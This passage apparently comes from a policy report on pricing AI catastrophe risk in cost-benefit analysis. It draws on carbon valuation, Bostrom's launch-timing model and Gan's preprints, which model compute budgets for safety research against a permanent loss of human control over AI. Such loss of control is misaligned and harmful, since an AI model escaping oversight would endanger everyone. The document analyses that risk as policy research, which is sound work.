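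Past carbon estimates give a reason to doubt the ends of any range. For emissions in 2020, the highest figure in the 2010 report was about $99 in 2020 dollars, while EPA's lowest figure in 2023 was $120. Officials who had treated the 2010 range as certain to contain the right answer would have had to abandon all of it. Farber reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also could not identify a robust range for global economic damage, because the estimates differed so widely and used such different methods.

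### Rules tested across the range

EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015 limited carbon dioxide from power stations. A year later, the agency limited methane leaks from new oil and gas equipment. It valued methane with the same models and discount rates it used for carbon dioxide. The next table gives the net benefit of each rule in a single year, calculated from EPA's estimates at the time.

| Climate value | Clean Power Plan in 2030 ($bn) | Methane rule in 2025 ($m) |
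|---|---|---|
| Average at 5% | 12 | −210 |
| Average at 3% | 26 | 160 |
| Average at 2.5% | 35 | 360 |
| 95th percentile at 3% | 67 | 1,270 |

The Clean Power Plan passed a cost-benefit test at every value for carbon dioxide damage, even zero, because it also reduced soot and smog. EPA put those health benefits at $14 billion or more and the plan's cost at $8.4 billion. The methane rule had few other priced benefits. It cost $530 million and prevented about 460,000 metric tons of emissions, so it broke even if each ton did about $1,150 of damage. The values for that damage ranged from $700 to $4,000 a ton, so it was uncertain whether the rule's benefits exceeded its cost.

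The Clean Power Plan passed the benefit-cost test, but the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that Congress had not given the agency the authority for it. The methane rule failed at one of the four values but lasted longer. Trump's first administration repealed most of it in 2020, and Congress cancelled the repeal in 2021. Graham and Noe observe that benefit-cost analysis has no formal role in such votes.

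A range can also determine how strict a standard should be. Suppose a moderate standard costs $200 million and prevents 10 million tons of carbon dioxide, while a strict one costs $500 million and prevents 15 million. The strict standard is better if a ton does more than $60 of damage. The 2010 range of $5 to $65 includes that figure, so it doesn't settle which standard is better. The strict standard is better across the whole range of $120 to $340. A third standard that costs $600 million and prevents 14 million tons is worse than the strict one at any positive value per ton.

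### The return to no price

In May 2025 the acting head of OIRA told agencies to stop putting a monetary value on greenhouse gases. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, expects the occasions for doing so to be "few to none". If a law requires an agency to consider emissions, the agency should do only the minimum required. If a court requires it to count them, it should report the quantity without a monetary value. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that the memo withdrew the figure of $190 a ton.

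Clark argues that dollar figures this uncertain would mislead the public, and that officials would weigh them against costs that are much better known. He lists eight uncertainties, including economic growth, population, technology, the discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Friedman reported in the New York Times that Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the social cost of carbon, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

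Clark is right that a single figure can look more reliable than it is. That is a reason to publish the range, not to leave out the price, because leaving it out gives the same total as setting it at zero. Most of the uncertainties he lists, including growth, population and the discount rate, also change the price of every ton by the same factor, so they cannot change the ranking of two standards that cost the same and prevent different quantities in the same years.

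Officials who follow Clark's instruction and count the tons without pricing them can still reject the third standard in the example, because it costs more than the strict one and prevents fewer tons of emissions. They can't determine whether the moderate or the strict standard has the larger net benefit, or show that either is better than no standard.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling still stands. Under Clark's memo, if an appeals court requires agencies to put a price on carbon emissions, they should ask the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's reasoning in other cases. In February 2026 EPA also repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for its climate rules. As a result, there are now fewer federal climate rules to which a price could apply.

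The Biden administration had also set the carbon price aside when that suited its purpose. EPA calculated the climate benefits of its 2024 vehicle standards but did not use the social cost of carbon to decide how strict they should be. Graham and Noe report that the agency considered the estimates too uncertain because they left out important kinds of damage. Uncertainty was thus a reason to keep a low price from limiting the standards in 2024 and a reason to count nothing in 2025. An AI agency could use an uncertain price either way, so requiring it to publish results across the whole range would be a useful safeguard.

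### A loss with no upper bound

The published ranges for the social cost of carbon all have an upper limit, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss from climate change might be unlimited.

1. Scientists have limited evidence about how much the climate will warm. They have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from the same evidence, which makes extreme warming more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
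2. Extreme warming could push consumption towards zero.
3. The less people have, the more an extra dollar is worth to them, and near zero its worth has no limit.
4. In a fat tail, that worth can rise faster than the probability falls. The expected loss then has no finite value.

The 2023 formula for valuing risk shows the third step. Under this formula, avoiding a 1% chance of losing 99.99% of consumption would be worth 56% of consumption, and avoiding a 1% chance of losing everything would be worth all consumption.

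A fat tail can make the expected loss unlimited even without the third step. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a loss of at least $1 trillion, and the probability falls by a fixed proportion each time the loss doubles. The table shows the expected loss from such events if the worst possible loss is $100 trillion and if it is $100 quadrillion, a thousand times as much.

| Probability after each doubling of the loss | Expected loss with a limit of $100 trillion | With a limit of $100 quadrillion |
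|---|---|---|
| Falls to a quarter | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Falls to a half | $56 billion | $125 billion |
| Falls to 71% | $190 billion | $6.3 trillion |

The limit makes no difference in the first row but determines almost the whole answer in the third. The rows differ mainly in events that nobody has seen, so a few decades of climate data or a few years of AI incidents could hardly distinguish the rows.

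Weitzman set a minimum for consumption, which makes the expected loss finite, and he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. But the size of the expected loss then depends on the minimum, and there is little evidence for where to set it.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only in special cases, when the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to very low consumption is strong enough. He argued that if both conditions hold, society should also pay without limit to avoid any tiny chance of ruin, such as an asteroid strike, which nobody does. Governments can also learn and change course before the worst happens.

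The last part of the reply is weaker for AI than for climate, because warming takes decades and a failure of control might take days. The first part convincingly rebuts the idea that a single calculation could justify unlimited spending. It doesn't show that the tail is unimportant, nor does Nordhaus claim that the tail is unimportant. He compares emissions to a game of "planetary roulette" and thinks governments should pay a premium to avoid it. Farber notes that Nordhaus admits the difficulty is knowing how large the premium should be. In a later book, Weitzman and Gernot Wagner proposed a carbon price high enough to make warming of 6°C almost impossible, which bases the premium on how much risk people will tolerate.

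If the interval has no upper bound, any rule that lowers the probability of catastrophe, however slightly, passes the cost-benefit test when the price put on catastrophe is high enough. Officials can therefore no longer reject such a rule on the grounds that it fails at every price in the interval. They can still approve a rule that passes at the lower bound, and they can still drop Rule C.

The methods that force a choice do worse. Suppose a new rule costs $2 trillion and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 3.1 in 10,000, slightly more than B does for $2 billion. B is better unless a catastrophe would cost more than about $200 quadrillion, well above the $114 quadrillion value of all lives at a VSL of $14.2 million. But without an upper bound on the cost of a catastrophe, minimax regret favors the new rule, because the regret from choosing B has no limit. An official who uses minimax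 regret therefore has to set and defend an upper bound, even if it is very high.

### Farber's alternatives

Farber objects that the 2003 Circular treats unquantifiable risk as an afterthought. Agencies may present scenarios when they cannot estimate the odds, but the Circular does not explain how to build them or how to use the results. His criticism applies again now that the 2003 version is back in force.

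Farber first defends the dislike of unknown odds as reasonable. In a well-known experiment, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or an urn with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on, which is inconsistent with any single estimate of the mixture. Farber thinks this preference may make more sense outside the laboratory, because when two models of a danger disagree completely, the real process may differ from both.

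For practical use he favours the weighted average of the best and worst expected results. Officials would have to answer three questions:

- What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
- What is the worst?
- How much weight should each have?

In Farber's example, one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion. An official who gives the $10 billion model a weight of 70%, and is otherwise indifferent to risk, would plan for $7.3 billion. Farber values the method because politicians and the public can see the official's judgement and argue about it. The method also shows that someone has to set a limit on the worst case, because without one, giving that case any weight above zero makes the average infinite.

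He also recommends robust decision making, a method from RAND that does not require a weight. Analysts test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and repeat. For frontier AI, they could vary the price of a catastrophe, the initial risk and the effect of each rule. This would show whether a rule fails mainly when the assumed price of a catastrophe is low or when companies evade the safety tests. Officials can address evasion by changing the rule. The method depends on good models, though, and analysts have much better models of the climate than of how an AI developer would respond to a new rule.

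Farber wanted OMB to adapt wording from the White House's rules for environmental impact statements, which agencies write for major projects. Those rules required agencies to discuss catastrophic effects that had credible scientific support, even if their probability was low. The White House withdrew the rules in 2025, but an agency could still apply the same standard voluntarily. The standard would suit frontier AI because it excludes pure speculation without requiring a numerical probability.

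### Whether review would block a frontier AI rule

Supporters of AI regulation have a plausible reason to fear federal review, because a rule's costs, including slower innovation, are easier to put in dollars than a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe. An analysis could then show a large net cost and mention catastrophe only in an accompanying paragraph. Graham and Noe want OIRA to watch for rules that could harm beneficial innovations, and use AI as their example, though they accept that some regulation may be needed.

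In practice, agencies rarely quantify all of a rule's costs and benefits. Graham and Noe cite a survey in which only two of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 had fully quantified costs and benefits. OIRA seldom rejects a rule. Susan Dudley, who ran the office from 2007 to 2009, reported in 2022 that it recorded about 6% of rules as withdrawn and fewer than 1% as returned to the agency. These figures understate OIRA's influence, because agencies may weaken or abandon a rule before they submit it.

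The courts have become stricter with agencies. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate mercury from power stations. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Graham and Noe expect the two decisions together to make benefit-cost analysis almost indispensable.

Courts have recently struck down two rules that imposed duties similar to those in frontier AI laws. In 2023 an appeals court rejected a rule that required fishing boats to carry tracking devices, because it found the benefits insignificant compared with the financial cost and loss of privacy. In 2026 a Texas court rejected a rule that had tripled the cost of notifying the government about mergers, partly because the agency had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs.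 A rule that requires AI developers to report on their models could fail for the same reason, even if the reports cost little.

But neither decision requires an agency to put a monetary value on a catastrophe. In *Michigan*, the Supreme Court said explicitly that it was not requiring an analysis that assigns a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld a rule that made some investment funds register and report data. The regulator had not quantified the benefit of preventing another financial crisis, and the court replied that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". This is the closest precedent for a frontier AI reporting rule, because both rules impose a small duty to help prevent a rare and very damaging event. However, the case predates *Loper Bright*, and other courts may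 be less willing to accept unquantified benefits.

An agency would therefore have a better chance in court if it published a range for the value of avoiding catastrophe, a break-even value and its evidence that the rule works. Judges could not check a bare assertion that any reduction in extinction risk is worth the cost. For a cheap reporting rule, the evidence would probably be harder to defend than the value placed on avoiding catastrophe.

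Lack of legal authority and political opposition seem more likely to stop a federal rule than the dollar value placed on a catastrophe. The Clean Power Plan failed for lack of authority, even though its benefits exceeded its costs at every carbon value. OIRA accepted a carbon price of $190 under one president and prohibited any price under the next. An administration that opposes AI rules can stop them without a cost-benefit test, because its agencies can decline to propose any, and OIRA does not review that decision.

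A later Congress could also remove a rule that had survived review. By February 2026, presidents had signed 42 resolutions cancelling federal rules under a 1996 law, 38 of them signed by Trump. Once a rule is cancelled this way, the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form without new legislation. Congress also cannot use a resolution to repair the weak part of a rule and keep the rest, so such a vote is a poor substitute for the scheduled review that real-option reasoning supports.

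### Where carbon is a poor guide to AI

Carbon is a useful comparison for the price put on harm, which is uncertain but the same for every rule. It is a much worse comparison for effectiveness, because two carbon standards usually differ by a known number of tons, while it may be uncertain which of two AI rules lowers the risk more.

The carbon price also applies to a small change in a large total, so a rule that prevents a million tons of emissions is worth about a million times as much as one that prevents a single ton. The price of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, applies to an event that either happens or does not. Because safety measures can overlap, as in Shulman and Thornley's pandemic example, an agency cannot simply add up the values of several AI rules.

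Many carbon rules also reduce soot and smog, and those benefits alone may exceed a rule's costs, even before climate benefits are counted. An AI rule could have similar additional benefits if it also prevented ordinary accidents or fraud, but a rule designed only to prevent loss of control would not.

Governments have also had time to correct the carbon price. EPA's central figure in 2023 was about six times the one from 2010, after adjusting for inflation and the year of emission. The low early price may have led agencies to choose weaker standards. Later officials could tighten those standards, although the gases already emitted would stay in the air. If a low price on catastrophe led officials to reject an AI rule that would have prevented one, they might not get another chance to adopt it.

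## Rules that slow frontier development

Most carbon rules cost money. A rule that slows frontier AI may also cost lives, because some patients would die before a new treatment reached them. The VSL then applies to both sides of the account:

net benefit = VSL × (expected deaths avoided − expected deaths from delay) − other costs

When its costs other than deaths are small, a rule that slows frontier development passes a cost-benefit test if it prevents more deaths than it causes. The value of a statistical life (VSL) then affects the size of the net benefit, but rarely whether it is positive or negative.

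### Lives on both sides

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule delays AI-designed medicines by six months. The medicines would save a million lives a year, so the delay leads to 500,000 deaths. The rule also costs $100 billion, and it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people.

| Cut in probability | Deaths avoided | Deaths from delay | Net benefit at a VSL of $5 million | Net benefit at $15 million |
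|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 500,000 | $1.4 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| 1 in 16,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | −$0.1 trillion | −$0.1 trillion |
| 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | −$0.6 trillion | −$1.6 trillion |

In the first row, the rule breaks even at a VSL of about $333,000, far below any figure American agencies use. In the last row, it produces a net loss at every VSL, and the loss grows as the VSL rises. Tripling the VSL changes neither result, but halving the rule's effect on the probability turns a large gain into a loss.

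Officials can also often rank two such rules without a VSL. A three-month delay that lowered the probability by 0.75 in 10,000 would prevent 600,000 deaths and cause 250,000. If its other costs were $50 billion, it would save more lives on balance than the six-month rule in the first row and cost less money, so it would be better at every VSL.

The answer depends much more on whose lives count. If the American government counts only Americans, the rule in the first row avoids 34,000 deaths. If Americans would have received the new medicines first, they might account for 60,000 of the deaths from delay, and the rule would fail. If they accounted for only 20,000, the rule would save 14,000 American lives on net and break even at a VSL of about $7.1 million, which is within the range agencies use. The VSL therefore matters again when the number of deaths avoided is close to the number caused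 by delay.

Counting future generations adds to the loss from extinction but not to the deaths from delay. Other costs aside, the rule in the last row passes if each death in the catastrophe counts for more than 1.25 deaths from delay. Including one future generation, as Jones does, would make each count for 3. Counting years of life instead of deaths can have a similar effect. If victims of the catastrophe would lose 40 years each and patients who missed a cure would lose 10, the same rule would save 16 million years of life and lose 5 million.

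Nobody knows how many people would die because of a delay. The number depends on whether AI produces cures, how soon patients get them and whether the rule affects medical systems. A rule that exempted specialised medical software might avoid many of these deaths, so officials shouldn't assume that each month a frontier model is delayed also delays medicine by a month.

### Accepting risk for growth or longer life

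Before he estimated safety spending, Jones asked in a 2024 paper how much existential risk people should accept for faster growth. In his model, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe it in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, AI can raise the economy's growth rate but has a small probability of causing human extinction. Whether people should use it depends crucially on how risk-averse they are and on whether the satisfaction they get from consumption has an upper limit.

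A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that a year of life at today's consumption is worth five times that consumption, and that AI will either kill everyone at once or raise consumption permanently. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which people would still be better off on average. The elasticity measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer.

| Consumption rises to | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 3 |
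|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 times | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 58% | 17% | 9% |

At an elasticity of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. At 2 or 3, satisfaction approaches a limit as consumption grows, and people who are already comfortable would accept little extra risk for extraordinary wealth. The acceptable risk also depends on the value of life, and in the middle cell of the table it would fall from 15% to 8% if a year of life were worth ten times its consumption.

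The result is different if AI offers longer life. If it would double everyone's remaining years at today's consumption, people would break even at a risk of 50%, regardless of the elasticity or the monetary value of a year of life. That value cancels out because years are both what people risk and what they hope to gain. The prospect of cures can therefore justify fast development at much higher risks than the prospect of higher income can.

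### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and a successful superintelligence might prevent that. Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, so he does not count the loss of people who would never be born.

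In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the risk of killing everyone is as high as 97%. If people have 40 years left and could have 1,400, a 3% chance of success gives them 42 years on average. Bostrom does not claim that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add progress in safety, discounting, differences in quality of life and the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving priority to the worse off shortens the best timeline further.

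In the models, waiting can be better than launching immediately, because it gives researchers time to reduce the risk. Suppose that 1% of people die each year, that a successful superintelligence would end those deaths, and that the risk of extinction from launching it is 20% today. The best launch date can then be calculated without a VSL. If research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after eight years, when the risk is about 9%. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is four years. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, waiting only adds deaths.

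For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprints his slogan for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed deploying AGI against waiting and was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Better safety techniques might encourage such actors to deploy sooner, so spreading the techniques would not always reduce existential risk.

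Critics of Bostrom's paper object to the gamble itself. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly an argument for rushing and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so faster medical progress might help him, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65. His summary gives little weight to the pause that Bostrom recommends, though even with a brief pause, development would go much faster than many people who fear extinction would choose.

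An average also doesn't show who gains. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 5 years left would break even at an 80% risk of immediate death, but a person with 60 years left would break even at 25%. A policy based on the average could impose on young people a risk that only older people have reason to take. Many older people would refuse that risk too, because they care about what happens to their children.

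Medicine may also improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could considerably delay the best launch date. In the example where research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.1% would extend the best wait from 8 years to 29. Anyone who uses the model to set policy therefore needs to forecast ordinary medical progress as well as AI risk.

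The largest omission is future people. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he left the impersonal perspective, which would count future people, for later work. If counting future generations tripled the loss from extinction, the best wait in the example would rise from 8 years to 19. The paper is useful evidence about what one ethical view implies, but a government that also cares about future people can't rely on its timetable.

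### Adopting a technology while learning about its harms

Bostrom's pause ends with a single decision to launch, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology that an economy can adopt one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely.

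In their example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years reduce the probability that one is still to come to about 8%, and 40 quiet years reduce it to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss:

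αQ(N) − Q(O) > μλη × [Q(O) ÷ (ρ − g(O)) + (δ − α)Q(N) ÷ (ρ − g(N))]

The left side is the new technology's output minus the old one's. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is how soon it tends to arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains the output that a sector unable to switch back would lose and the damage it would do, where δ is the size of the damage, ρ is the discount rate, and g is each technology's growth rate.

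Damages in the example range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that adopt cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth delays full adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The first sectors, however, adopt sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of about 18 by the paper's formula.

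The value placed on harm affects when sectors adopt the technology more than the order in which they adopt it. If the most harmful sector did damage worth ten times its output instead of five, the same formula gives about 54 years for full adoption of the slower technology instead of 43, but the least harmful sectors would still adopt first.

Firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm they cause to others. A tax could correct this, but the government would need a monetary value for the harm in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-harm sectors can adopt freely and high-harm sectors have to wait until a set date. To design one, officials mainly need to know which sectors could do the most harm, though they still have to choose the cutoff and the date.

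In the model, society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as Gans argues, the case for waiting is weaker. The authors also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that their parameter values are hugely uncertain. Like the case for revisable rules, their argument for gradual adoption applies better to disinformation and cyberattacks than to extinction. It also concerns the use of a technology, but a laboratory could lose control of a frontier model before any other firm adopted it.

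### A service budget and a deadline

Two 2026 preprints by Gan set limits on what safety may cost, which avoids having to put a price on catastrophe. The one on frontier compute models a laboratory that initially uses 50% of its computing power for research into more capable AI, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research. The regulator chooses how these shares change during a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

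The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI, subject to two limits. The first is a service budget, which in the main case caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The second is a deadline, under which no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory.

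The next table compares rules that take the extra computing power from customers. Each intervention uses the whole 11.5% budget.

| Rule | Share of computing power for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | More than a third at first, then falling to 5% | 51.0% |

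Spending early works better because the knowledge protects every later AI model, and because customers lose less while the models are relatively weak. The last rule is better than the constant share whatever value officials put on a catastrophe, since customers lose the same amount under both. None of these rules delays any advance in capability, so in this model most of the available safety comes from moving computing power and very little from slowing down. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by at most another 0.91 points at this budget.

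The fall from 75% to 51% follows from assumed inputs. Gan takes the 75%, the 18 months and the one-year lead from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same method lowers it to 14%. He presents the numbers as a conditional scenario, not as estimates. Both papers are preprints. Gan used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, though he checked the output himself. Independent replication would be valuable before anyone relied on the figures.

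The choice of who should give up computing power also depends on valuation. Cutting capability research postpones better models, while cutting customers' share reduces their services immediately. In the baseline, customers should give up computing power if they could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's total once the takeoff period ends. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. This threshold depends on how quickly extra services lose value to customers. It falls to 42.9% under one assumption and rises to 239.9% under another, which would mean that research should always contribute. Gan describes this as a choice about how to value services, which evidence on safety cannot settle.

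His finding that early commitment has little downside comes from testing rules against 13 ways safety research might work. He chooses between the rules by minimax regret, measuring regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. He does not need to put a price on catastrophe, because every rule he compares has to stay within the same budget. In the ten cases where safety work does not make AI more capable, a fixed rule is never more than 0.28 points worse than the best choice with full information. Where safety work does make AI more capable, the largest regret at the 11.5% budget is 5.90 points if customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees at the end. Learning in advance whether this side effect exists would reduce that regret to zero, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

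If the danger continues after the takeoff period, the same fixed rule has low regret but still leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. The regret is low because no other feasible rule would do much better.

### What a risk ceiling can promise

In his other preprint, Gan studies a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to meet the 12-month deadline. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

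1. Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff period and a year of delay.
4. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed level, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can keep both promises.

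Gan finds a rule that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety. At the 69% level, the rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of services over five years, including all services in the first two years. Gan leaves open whether any rule works between 57% and 69%.

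Some rules that slow AI could make a catastrophe more likely. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development only leaves dangerous models in use for longer. In the scenario, a rule limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Such a rule avoids no deaths and may delay cures, so it fails a cost-benefit test at every value of a statistical life (VSL).

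Under the model's baseline assumptions, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, contrary to Bostrom's advice to pause late, and lowers the probability from 75% to 15%. A later pause is clearly better only if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best time to pause is then after about nine months, but this lowers the final probability only from 30% to 27%. Pausing late is therefore good advice only if working with stronger models teaches researchers much more about safety, which nobody has measured.

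### The price inside the limit

A regulator can write a ceiling or a budget into a rule without stating what a catastrophe would cost, but someone has to choose the limit, as with the targets in cost-effectiveness analysis, and that choice implies a dollar value for a catastrophe. The next table uses Gan's results for three service budgets, with customers giving up the computing power. Gan measures services with an index, so the dollar figures use an invented value of $1 trillion for services during the takeoff period. The last column gives the value of a catastrophe at which each budget becomes better than the one in the row above.

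| Service budget | Probability of catastrophe | Cost | Incremental break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0 | |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | $115 billion | $0.48 trillion |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | $345 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | $691 billion | $5.8 trillion |

A regulator who chooses the 11.5% budget from this list is acting as if a catastrophe would cost between $0.48 trillion and $1.5 trillion. If the cost could be anywhere from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, as in the worked example, having some budget is better than having none at every value in that range. Which of the three budgets is best depends on where in the range the cost falls, and the largest is best at any value above $5.8 trillion.

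Choosing between two rules that meet the same risk ceiling can require putting a price on catastrophe. At the assumed productivity, the rule with a full year of safety research leaves a 2% probability of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of five years' services. A version with 7.5 months of research leaves an 8% probability, and customers lose 4.1%. Assuming those five years of services are worth $10 trillion, the stricter rule is better only if a catastrophe would cost more than about $15 trillion.

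Gan sets the ceiling at the level that would use up the whole year of lead at the assumed productivity, rather than basing it on how much risk people should tolerate. The deadline therefore determines the ceiling. The deadline also implies a value judgement, because it allows a delay of 11 months but forbids one of 13, however much the extra two months would improve safety. A monthly ceiling by itself also gives less protection than it seems to, since a laboratory that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would have a 77.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed.

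Limits still have practical advantages. People who disagree about the price of a catastrophe may agree on a budget, and inspectors can check shares of computing power more easily than a monetary estimate of extinction. A regulator who sets a limit should publish the price it implies, so others can see whether that price is far below the value of the lives at risk.

A service budget can also hide deaths from delay, because Gan's index does not distinguish between entertainment and medical research. Suppose the services lost under the 11.5% budget would have saved a million lives, and a loss of control would kill all 8 billion people. The best rule in his scenario removes nearly half of a small initial risk. It would save more lives than the delay lost only if that initial risk were above about 1 in 4,000, whatever the VSL.

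## Attempts to narrow the range

Researchers and legislators have tried to replace the wide range of values for a catastrophe with something officials can use more easily. A group at Harvard wants insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI disasters. RAND has asked experts which laws and policies would lower the risk of catastrophe, and researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon have modelled how a safety rule could raise that risk. State legislatures have avoided putting a value on catastrophe by writing a number of deaths or dollars into law.

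### Pricing imagined disasters

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims. They cannot do this for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody can list all the forms one might take. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing detailed stories of possible disasters and asking insurers to put a probability and a loss on each. This is meant to avoid what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

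1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a story about one catastrophe. The story sets out who acts, what they do, in what order and where.
2. Underwriters, the insurance staff who assess risks, estimate how likely the story is over a given period and how large the loss would be.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
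4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into one figure for the known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers. Underwriters can estimate the medical bills and the business lost while the subway is closed, but they can do little with "an AI disaster". The most useful stories include a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In this one, the terrorist's request to the AI model could have alerted the security agencies.

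The agency writes the stories and the underwriters estimate how likely they are, so a frightening story does not get a high probability just because it is vivid. This works only if the underwriters don't exaggerate the probabilities themselves. If they do, one story can push the estimated risk past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to balance that one.

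### The formal model

The calculation comes from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the average loss from each is ξ. If N(t) catastrophes have happened by time t, and Z is the loss from each one, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected loss per year is λ × ξ. An analyst who relies on past events estimates λ by dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of years observed. For a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, this gives zero, however bad it would be. The stories add a second term:

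known risk = λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

An analyst who skips the exercise may still account for a share π of the risk from imagined disasters. Her estimate is then too low by (1 − π) × λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined). Suppose that two accidents a year cost $1 billion each, and that underwriters expect an imagined disaster costing $500 billion once a century. Together, these make the known risk $7 billion a year. If she accounts for only a fifth of the risk from the imagined disaster, she estimates $3 billion a year.

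This result assumes that the underwriters are right on average. It shows that an analyst who ignores the stories gets a lower figure than the underwriters do, but it can't show that the underwriters' figure is closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which make the estimates less precise. An error in the same direction for every story would be more serious, and there are no real catastrophes to reveal it.

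The paper is also unclear about how to combine scenarios, since one formula adds their expected losses and another averages them. If one disaster has an expected cost of $5 billion a year and a separate one $1 billion, the sum is $6 billion and the average is $3 billion. Averaging makes sense for different versions of the same disaster, but for separate disasters it would mean that adding a mild scenario lowers the estimated risk.

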